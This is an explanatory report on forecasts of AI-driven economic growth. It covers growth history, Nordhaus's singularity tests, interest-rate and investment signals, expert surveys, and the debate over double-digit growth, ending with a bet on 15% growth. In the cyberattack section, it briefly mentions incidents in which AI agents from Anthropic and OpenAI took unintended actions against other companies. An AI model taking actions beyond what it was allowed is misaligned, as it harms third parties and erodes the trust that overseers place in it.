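Such errors cast little doubt on whether growth accelerated. Roodman's series implies average growth of 0.05% a year between 10,000 BC and 1820. If the starting figure were ten times too low, the average would be 0.03%, and if it were ten times too high, 0.07%. All three rates are tiny compared with modern growth. But the same errors could change the shape of the curve, which a forecaster needs to predict when growth will speed up again.

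### A century and a half at 2%

The modern US record is much better measured and gives far less support for acceleration. Since the 1870s Americans have adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet, and income per person has still grown by about 2% a year. Some of these inventions also made research easier. In the article that Conversable Economist quotes, Charles Jones writes that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate."

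According to Jones, a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Someone who foresaw this in 1970 might well have forecast a new growth regime.

In his February 2026 slides, Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without these inventions, and that AI could be the next great idea that keeps it at 2% for a while longer. He calls this view pessimistic but possible. In the abstract of his 2026 article, he also considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

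Jones can hold both views because no earlier invention replaced human labour in general. Electric motors replaced muscle and computers replaced clerks who did sums, but factories and offices still needed people, and the number of people grew slowly. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* identifies labour as probably the only important input that an economy can't easily increase as it grows. So 150 years of 2% growth is good evidence about narrow AI, but much weaker evidence about machines that could do all work.

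But the steam engine didn't replace labour in general either, and growth changed regime anyway. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* contrasts the steady 2% growth since 1900 with the large acceleration over the past 300 years and the even larger one over the past 10,000. Forecasters who look only at the period since 1870 are using data with no regime change in it, while the longer record contains only two or three, whose causes are still disputed.

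### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2021) looked for signs of an approaching "singularity", a point after which growth accelerates sharply because of computing and AI. In his model, whether growth accelerates this way depends on how well information technology can substitute for other inputs.

Spending on computers is one clue to whether a singularity is approaching. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, firms buy four times as much computing relative to those inputs, and relative spending on it doubles. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much, and relative spending falls by 29%. Before a singularity, then, information technology should take a growing share of investment and income, capital's share of income should rise, and productivity growth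 should speed up.

Nordhaus found that capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but productivity growth was not accelerating. He concluded that a singularity was not near. Even the measures that were moving toward the levels his model required would have needed about a century to reach them.

The next table updates three of these measures. The productivity and capital figures come from Jones and Tonetti, who used data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

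| Measure | Sign of an approaching singularity | US record |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Speeds up | TFP growth averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023 |
| Capital's share of business income | Rises towards 100% | 35% in 1950, 33% in 2000, 42% in 2023 |
| Computers' share of business income | Rises | 4.3% around 2000, 3.0% recently |

Capital's share of income has changed the most. If it kept rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach 100% in about 150 years, but most income still goes to workers. The rise also began long before firms used modern AI, and it could have other causes, such as large companies gaining the power to charge higher prices.

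But a steady capital share wouldn't rule out faster growth. In the middle case of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which people always do some tasks but fewer over time, the capital share settles at about 36% while growth accelerates, because wider automation and better machines have opposite effects on it.

Nordhaus's tests also work best if the change is gradual. They measure how well past computers could substitute for other inputs, and general AI would be a much better substitute than a spreadsheet or a database. If AI became able to do most work within a few years, earlier data would give little warning.

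### What interest rates can reveal

Financial market prices depend on what investors expect, so they could give an earlier signal than GDP. The most prominent attempt to use them is *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which argues that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would rise sharply if investors expected explosive growth.

A person who expects to be ten times richer in 20 years has little reason to save today, and some reason to borrow. If most people want to save less and borrow more, interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Economists often summarise this with the Ramsey rule:

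real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is how much people prefer to have things sooner. γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Fear of extinction also raises interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to use the money. High interest rates therefore couldn't show whether investors expected rapid growth or feared extinction.

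Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When long-term real rates were higher, GDP tended to grow faster over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link using surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries. The bonds have existed for only a few decades and the 20-year periods overlap, so the four-country comparison contains few independent observations. All of the evidence also comes from ordinary differences in growth, far below 30%.

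When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, in an online post, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Low real interest rates are better evidence against confidence in explosive growth than against a small chance of it. A bond that pays $100, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years costs $41 at a real interest rate of 3%. If investors think there is some chance that explosive growth will make everyone so rich by then that $100 hardly matters to them, the price they will pay falls by the same percentage as that chance, so a small chance lowers it only slightly.

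| Chance of explosive growth | Price of the bond | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $41 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $37 | 3.4% |
| 50% | $21 | 5.4% |
| 90% | $4 | 11.2% |

A 10% chance would raise the rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which a change in government borrowing or inflation risk could easily hide, but the rise from a 90% chance would be obvious.

Some economists dispute even the direction of the effect. Decker (2025), in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, points out that growth brings new and better products as well as more of the old ones. If money could buy a cure for dementia in 2045 but not today, people might save more to afford it, and interest rates would fall. Uncertainty can also lower rates. A worker who thinks AI might make her rich or might take her job has good reason to save.

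Bond prices have moved the opposite way from what the simple argument implies. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term interest rates fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Rates on inflation-protected bonds also fell.

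Andrews and Farboodi then grouped the releases by how forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus changed afterwards. The fall was clear only for releases after which the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier. In the simplest model, with a γ of 2, the average fall means that investors lowered their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. It could also mean that they thought an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, had become slightly less likely. Either change would be an odd response to news that AI is progressing faster.

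Other explanations fit such news better. AI might shift wealth towards people who already own a lot and save much of their income, which would raise demand for safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. The falls remained after many checks, including dropping up to three releases and controlling for other economic news, but 30 dates in three years is a small sample.

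The results suggest that bond investors pay attention to AI, but not that they expect explosive growth. A fall in interest rates after a new model appears doesn't show that investors expect little from AI.

### Building data centres and using AI

Investment is another possible signal. Andrews and Farboodi cite Wachter and Wachter (2026), who infer from the spending of large US technology companies that those companies expect high GDP growth, though with great uncertainty. But a company can also invest heavily to take customers from its rivals, which might make its owners rich without making the economy grow much faster.

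Spending on data centres adds to GDP whether or not the AI proves useful. Suppose a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the United States, doubles its yearly spending on data centres from $300 billion to $600 billion. If half the extra money buys imported chips, the other $150 billion adds 0.5% to GDP, provided the builders and electricians weren't needed elsewhere. The imported chips don't count because GDP covers only what the country produces.

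| Year | Spending on data centres | Effect on GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 billion | None |
| 2 | $600 billion | +0.5 points |
| 3 | $600 billion | None |
| 4 | $300 billion | −0.5 points |

Construction adds to growth only while spending on it is rising. In year 3 the companies build as much as in year 2, so construction adds nothing to growth, and in year 4 it reduces growth.

If AI run in the new data centres helps lawyers, engineers and insurance clerks raise the whole economy's output by 1%, that gain continues after construction ends. If the gain arrived in year 4, falling construction would hide half of it in the GDP figures. Strong GDP growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI makes people more productive, and weak growth after the boom wouldn't rule that out.

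Replacing old chips adds another distortion. If about 30% of computing equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, as GATE assumes, an economy with $1 trillion of it has to spend about $300 billion a year to keep the same amount. The part of that spending that goes to domestic production counts towards GDP, even though the total amount of computing doesn't grow.

TFP separates construction from use better than GDP does, because it subtracts the contribution of extra capital. Productivity in industries that use AI but build little of it, such as law or insurance, would be more informative still. Even there, firms reorganising around AI may look less productive for a few years because of the J-curve.

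### What the figures can distinguish

Korinek and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI's effects on the US labour market had been fairly muted so far, even though its use had grown rapidly. Studies of starting pay in the most exposed jobs have had mixed results. Korinek and colleagues point out that this is consistent both with AI's effects staying modest and with the first stage of a much larger change.

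Growth data could soon rule out some of the possibilities. Suppose recessions and recoveries typically move yearly growth about 2 percentage points away from its average. An economist would then need about a century of data to be reasonably sure that average growth had risen from 2% to 2.4%, the rate in the modest scenario for 2030. Two years of data would be enough to detect a rise to 5.4%, the rate in the substantial scenario. A single year of 15% growth would be hard to explain as chance, except during recovery from a disaster.

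GDP is much less useful for predicting where growth will end up. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, GDP follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines ever learn the last few tasks. Those tasks hardly affect GDP until they start to hold the economy back, so a forecaster would learn more by tracking whether machines can do them.

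## Why do growth forecasts for general AI differ so widely?

Forecasters have to rely on theory and judgement because current growth figures can't show what general AI would do to an economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked five groups for their growth forecasts and reasons. Even for a world in which AI outperforms people at most work, no group's typical forecast came near the 10% or more that some leaders of AI companies predict.

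### What the survey found

The researchers invited 4,866 experts to complete a survey that took about eight hours. Only 121 of them ended up in the final sample: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. Two of the 121 were from the group of well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates. The sample also included 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate predictions.

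Everyone read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by 2030. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 2.0% a year |
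| Moderate | Almost all programming jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% | 2.6% a year |
| Rapid | Outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks; help in any home or factory | 14% | 3.3% a year |

Without assuming any scenario, the median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. Under the rapid scenario, economists forecast 3.5% a year for 2045–2049, superforecasters 4.0% and the AI specialists 5.3%. Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' forecast for that scenario as growth of around 4%, about as fast as the US economy grew from 1951 to 1973.

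Economists most often justified such modest forecasts by pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought mass unemployment or unrest could hold growth back in the rapid scenario.

The rapid scenario describes what AI can do but does not specify how many firms use it. AI can do "most" tasks in this scenario, so people could still be needed for the rest. An economist who forecasts 3.5% growth in this scenario might therefore forecast far more if machines could do all work.

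### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Karger and colleagues also worked out where the spread in economists' forecasts comes from. They measured it by variance, a standard measure of how far numbers lie from their average, and divided it into four parts. These are the shares for growth in 2025–2029:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
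| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of AI contributes about 50 times as much to the spread in growth forecasts as disagreement about AI's progress. But most of the spread comes from each economist's own uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1.2% and a 10% chance that it would be above 5.5%.

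Tom Cunningham, whose collection of predictions includes *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), had concluded the opposite. He thought forecasters mostly accepted the same economic logic but disagreed about how fast AI would improve.

The 0.3% is so small partly because these economists don't expect rapid AI to change growth much. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, roughly the range covered by the middle half of the sample. If both think rapid AI would add one percentage point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 2.6 points, and the likelihood of rapid AI would be a major source of disagreement. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts, so a forecast of 30% would have counted as 10%.

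People might also have imagined different kinds of AI when they read about the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken their case against Cunningham, but they found that most people who departed from the description did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. This still matters because physical work limits growth in many of the models.

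A separate panel that answered similar questions in February 2026 provides better evidence for their conclusion. Its members thought rapid progress was more likely than the main sample did, but their economic forecasts were nearly the same.

Each explanation probably holds for some pairs of forecasters. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.55% over a decade and Trammell and Korinek's models of full automation differ mostly in the AI they assume, as Cunningham's account implies. But some economists expect extraordinary AI and still forecast single-digit growth. Ben Moll and Alex Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, yet they answer "probably not" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026).

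### The forecasts above 10%

Moll and Imas quote several of the forecasts they reject. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) gives his range as 10–20%. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the decade ahead. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which would mean growth of 100% a year if they came every year.

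Some of these predictions change quickly. In December 2025 Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years, according to NDTV Profit's *Triple-Digit US GDP Growth In 5 Years* (2025). The Tribune's *AI could double US GDP growth to 4% next year* reports that by September 2026 his guess for 2027 was about 4%, "maybe even more".

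Other high figures aren't forecasts. In October 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic told finance officials in Bangkok that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion today. Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* makes clear that this number comes from Anthropic's extreme scenario and is not a prediction. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) describes it as AI raising output by almost 50%, but the increase includes ordinary growth. In the model behind that scenario, GDP would reach about $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI adds about $11 trillion, or a third.

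The extreme scenario depends on businesses adopting AI very fast, but Clark has said he expects AI to spread more slowly than most people assume, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*.

Forecasts based on investment fall in between. Wachter and Wachter start from companies' spending on AI and stock market valuations. They infer that AI could add a total of 5 to 58 percentage points to GDP by 2030, and that long-term growth will average about 7% a year, with substantial risk around that figure.

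Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed about a dozen objections to explosive growth, which they define as roughly 30% a year. In their summary for Epoch AI, they put the odds of such growth this century at about even, or perhaps slightly better. Karger and colleagues describe these odds as conditional on the arrival of AI that can broadly replace human labour, but the odds in Epoch AI's summary include the chance that widespread automation doesn't happen. The conditional odds would therefore be higher. For example, if such AI had a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, an overall chance of 50% would mean a 71% chance of explosive growth once it arrived.

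These forecasters also have different AI and different years in mind.

| Forecast | AI assumed | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks | 2045–2049 | 3.5% a year |
| Moll and Imas's baseline | Very capable, but slow to change the economy | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% a year |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | Better than people at most knowledge work, but not physical work | 2030 | 15.4% |
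| Aschenbrenner | Beyond human level | Next decade | 30% a year or more |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Able to replace people at most or all tasks | By 2100 | 30% a year or more, with about even odds |

Several of these forecasts could all be right, because they cover different periods. If growth were 4% in the 2030s and 30% in the 2080s, Moll and Imas would be right about their period and Erdil and Besiroglu about theirs. But Aschenbrenner's forecast conflicts with Moll and Imas's baseline, because they cover nearly the same years.

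Some critics are really arguing about narrow AI. *From AI boom to economic bust*, an October 2026 opinion piece in The Korea Times, dismisses Amodei's range because AI will do little for childcare, care of the elderly, construction or hospitality. It puts manufacturing, law and banking at about 20% of the American and British economies, so doubling productivity there would raise output by only 20%. That is a reasonable argument about AI that can't do physical or personal work, but it doesn't cover AI that can. Even a 20% gain, spread over ten years, would add about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth and nearly double the US rate.

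### How rich would people have to become?

Moll and Imas suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, which is a simpler question than how fast the economy will grow. Becoming twice as rich by then would take growth of only 4.7% a year.

| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
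| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | 2,620 times |

This is a useful check on people who say "15%" without working out what it means. It is weaker as an argument that such growth won't happen, because our intuitions about wealth come from a world that grows by 2% a year. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu answers similar doubts by arguing that growth has accelerated by comparable amounts before, and that poorer countries catching up with richer ones have often grown at double-digit rates. Because those countries could copy existing technology, their growth doesn't show that the richest economies could match it, but it does show that a society can build factories, roads and power stations at that pace.

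Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and can produce it in a textbook growth model by letting machines replace workers. But they doubt that it will happen within 10 to 15 years, because they think it requires five conditions at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued spending on what machines produce, enough buyers and investment, no ruinous cyberattacks, and explosive progress in technology. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, similarly objects that the researcher Damon Binder's analysis of an "industrial explosion" shows that one is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

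If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. The chance would be higher than that because the conditions are linked, as AI good enough to automate research would probably also spread faster and be better at stopping cyberattacks. One of the five may not even be necessary, since machines that can do all work can bring double-digit growth through reinvestment, without any improvement in technology.

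### Fast automation everywhere

So far, many firms have adopted AI but use it only lightly. Nick Bloom and colleagues surveyed 6,000 executives and found that about 70% of firms used AI, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They reported little effect on productivity over the previous three years, but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. In August 2026, the share of US businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points, to 56.1%, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited by Nolan. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks that apart from coding agents, AI companies haven't yet built a product that makes most office workers much more productive.

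These figures are for AI that people still have to learn how to use. A firm might adopt an AI system faster if it could take over a job from ordinary written instructions, as a new employee does. Erdil and Besiroglu reply instead that automation could take decades and still bring very rapid growth. The largest estimate they find plausible is that full automation takes ten billion times as much computing as AI needs to start affecting the economy. They think better hardware and software could close even that gap in under 40 years, and that automating most work over 40 years would still speed up growth a great deal. An economy that became 50 times as large in that time would grow by an average of 10% a year.

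Slow adoption would therefore delay a change of regime without preventing it. A delay is enough to support Moll and Imas's claim, which covers only the next 10 to 15 years. Slow adoption is their strongest argument, because every technology the surveyed economists mention took longer than that.

### What people go on buying

Baumol's cost disease might lead people to spend a shrinking share of their money on what machines make cheap. Reviewers of Tom Davidson's earlier report on explosive growth made this point in comments quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*. One wrote that if productivity doubles every year for one product and never rises for another, overall productivity growth will eventually fall to zero.

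In a slower version, two products each account for half of spending, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Productivity grows by 20% a year in the first and not at all in the second.

| Year | First product's share of spending | Overall productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 29% | 6% |
| 20 | 14% | 3% |
| 40 | 3% | 0.5% |

Benjamin Jones gave the real example of farming in his review of the same report. Machines now do a great deal of farm work, but people can eat only so much. Imas points out that 40% of American workers once had farm jobs, and workers moved into factories and offices as those jobs disappeared.

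Moll and Imas list several things that could absorb this spending, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and work that customers want a person to do. Machines may learn messy jobs, such as finding a leak behind a wall, so these jobs may only delay a change of regime. Physical inputs such as energy would leave plenty of room for explosive growth at first but limit how long it lasts.

A lasting preference for human work could prevent the change altogether, at least in measured GDP, unless Trammell is right that people will keep finding new things to buy. Within 15 years, though, messy jobs are likely to matter more than this preference.

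### Who would buy the output?

Growth models usually assume that somebody buys whatever the economy can produce. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas explains how this assumption could fail. Workers spend most of their income, while rich owners of capital already have most of what they want and save more. If AI moves income from workers to these owners, total spending can fall.

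For example, suppose $100 billion a year moves from workers who spend 95% of it to owners who spend 40%. Consumer spending falls by $55 billion. Shops and factories then sell less, cancel investments and lay off more people, who also cut their spending. The economy could shrink even though it had become able to produce more.

Nolan notes that Anthropic's scenarios leave this problem out. Their 15.4% growth therefore assumes that somebody buys the output. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) raises a different doubt about demand, complaining that few economists ask what the extra productivity would be for. Growth comes from meeting people's needs and wants, and writing a hundred times as many reports might not meet many of them.

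But the owners can spend their savings, the other $60 billion, on robots and power stations. That is also demand, so total spending would rise by $5 billion. In the models of full automation, a large part of output goes into building more machines. Firms will build them only if they expect to sell something eventually, so this investment can't sustain demand if nobody wants to consume more. Governments can also tax the owners and give the money to people who will spend it. Clark argues that the extra tax revenue from rapid growth would let governments do much more to help displaced workers.

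A shortage of buyers is therefore more likely to cause deep recessions during the transition than to prevent a new growth regime. It could do lasting damage if the machines' owners had enough political power to block redistribution.

### Cyberattacks

AI could also help criminals destroy some of the wealth it creates. Surnow's *Who Pays?* gives examples of what cyberattacks already cost. A data breach cost the credit company Equifax more than $1 billion in security improvements alone, and in February 2025 North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Attacks that spread through many firms can cost whole economies billions.

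Marginal Revolution's *How much will cybersecurity costs rise?* (2026) cites a partial estimate that AI will raise the yearly cost of cybersecurity by $100 billion worldwide, or about 20%. That is a large sum for a company, but it is less than 0.1% of world output.

Even much larger losses might not affect growth for long. If cyberattacks began to destroy 5% of output every year, the economy would be 5% smaller than otherwise, but it could keep growing at its old rate. The losses would cancel 10% growth only if they kept rising as a share of output until they consumed nearly all of it.

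Fear of attacks by AI agents could do more damage than the thefts themselves. A bank that doesn't trust AI agents with its payment system will keep people in charge of it, which will limit how fast the bank can work. Nolan suggests that incidents in which agents from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against other companies may already have reduced trust. Distrust would delay the change of regime, perhaps by many years after a serious attack, but it would also give firms a strong reason to make the systems safer.

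### Research that keeps getting harder

Moll and Imas's last condition is that AI automates research and so makes technology improve explosively. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* argues that the evidence is against this, because each researcher now produces far less progress than in the past.

Erdil and Besiroglu had included falling research productivity in their calculations. In their model, growth still accelerates if α (alpha), their measure of the returns to adding machines and AI workers, is above 0.68. Doubling these inputs doubles output when α is one and raises it by 60% when α is 0.68. The threshold is below one because extra output also funds extra research, and the resulting ideas make up for the missing 40%.

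The Foundation for American Innovation replies that this result needs "a few mammoth assumptions". One large assumption is that people would not have to do any of the research or production. If they still had to do some, the inputs that can multiply would have a smaller effect, and α could fall below the threshold.

If research gets harder more quickly than Erdil and Besiroglu think, growth won't keep accelerating, but reinvestment alone could still raise it to a higher steady rate.

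### Regulation and control

Moll and Imas's five conditions don't include regulation, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider one of the strongest objections. Governments could ban uncertified AI from certain jobs, restrict the data developers use, or limit the largest training runs. A limit on training runs might be practical to enforce, since training a leading model takes huge data centres that are hard to hide.

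Rules restricting AI would have to last to prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu expect better algorithms to make AI cheaper to train, which would let more companies and countries build it. A government that held back AI would also give up income and perhaps military strength to rivals that didn't. They find little evidence that anyone could have permanently suppressed the technologies of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. They conclude that regulation is more likely to delay explosive growth than to prevent it, although they think the right set of rules could stop it.

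AI that people couldn't fully trust would have a similar effect, because they would have to supervise it. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of an economy in which 25% of tasks can't be automated for this reason. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, unlimited machines in the other 75% could at most quadruple output. If that took ten years, growth would average 15% a year and then fall back. Supervision would prevent lasting faster growth only if it remained necessary, and companies would have a strong incentive to make it unnecessary.

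### What GDP could miss

Moll and Imas expect GDP to miss some of AI's benefits. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, for instance, measured output can fall even though the student learns just as much.

In August 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that US statistics already leave out most of the income that the AI chip designer Nvidia generates in the country, because Nvidia doesn't make its own chips. They put the resulting error at about 0.3 percentage points of US growth, and think it could reach 2 points by 2028.

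The AI industry can also grow very fast while adding little to GDP growth, because it starts so small. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 459*, describes work by economists at the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada who found that the US "AI economy" was growing at 2,000% a year. An industry that makes up 0.01% of GDP and grows that fast adds only 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. If it grew as fast the next year and its prices held, it would add about 4 points. AI prices have been falling quickly, so the industry's share of spending would probably grow much more slowly than its output.

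Measurement problems could make it hard to tell growth of 2.5% from growth of 4.5%, which is most of the difference between the surveyed economists and Moll and Imas. They could hardly hide growth of 30% unless nearly all of it was in things that statisticians don't count. They are not a reason to expect that a change of growth regime won't happen or will come later.

### Why each side might be wrong

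Moll thinks people at AI companies expect too much because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. People in a company where AI now writes much of the code can easily imagine every other workplace changing as fast. According to Nolan, Moll compares this to Germany's 2022 gas crisis, when people in industry made the same mistake of judging the whole economy by their own part of it. Moll and Imas also mention wishful thinking and the appeal of elegant mathematics.

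Economists' forecasts may instead lean too heavily on past growth. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey displayed it prominently next to the questions, which could have influenced the answers.

### A bet on 15% growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet that Moll and Andrew Ho made in August 2026 with the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll's side wins. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000.

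The terms exclude a rebound from a recession by requiring output to be 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. They also count only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

At these odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side if it is lower. Nobody involved necessarily thinks the chance is exactly 20%. Money would be worth less to the winners in a world that had just become much richer, so a purely selfish bettor on fast growth would want better odds, though MacAskill's winnings would go to charity.

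Moll could win the bet even if the argument behind it is wrong. Moll and Imas say that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but Moll would still win if growth were 12% in 2032. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15.4% in 2030, which would make the bet very close once population growth was subtracted.
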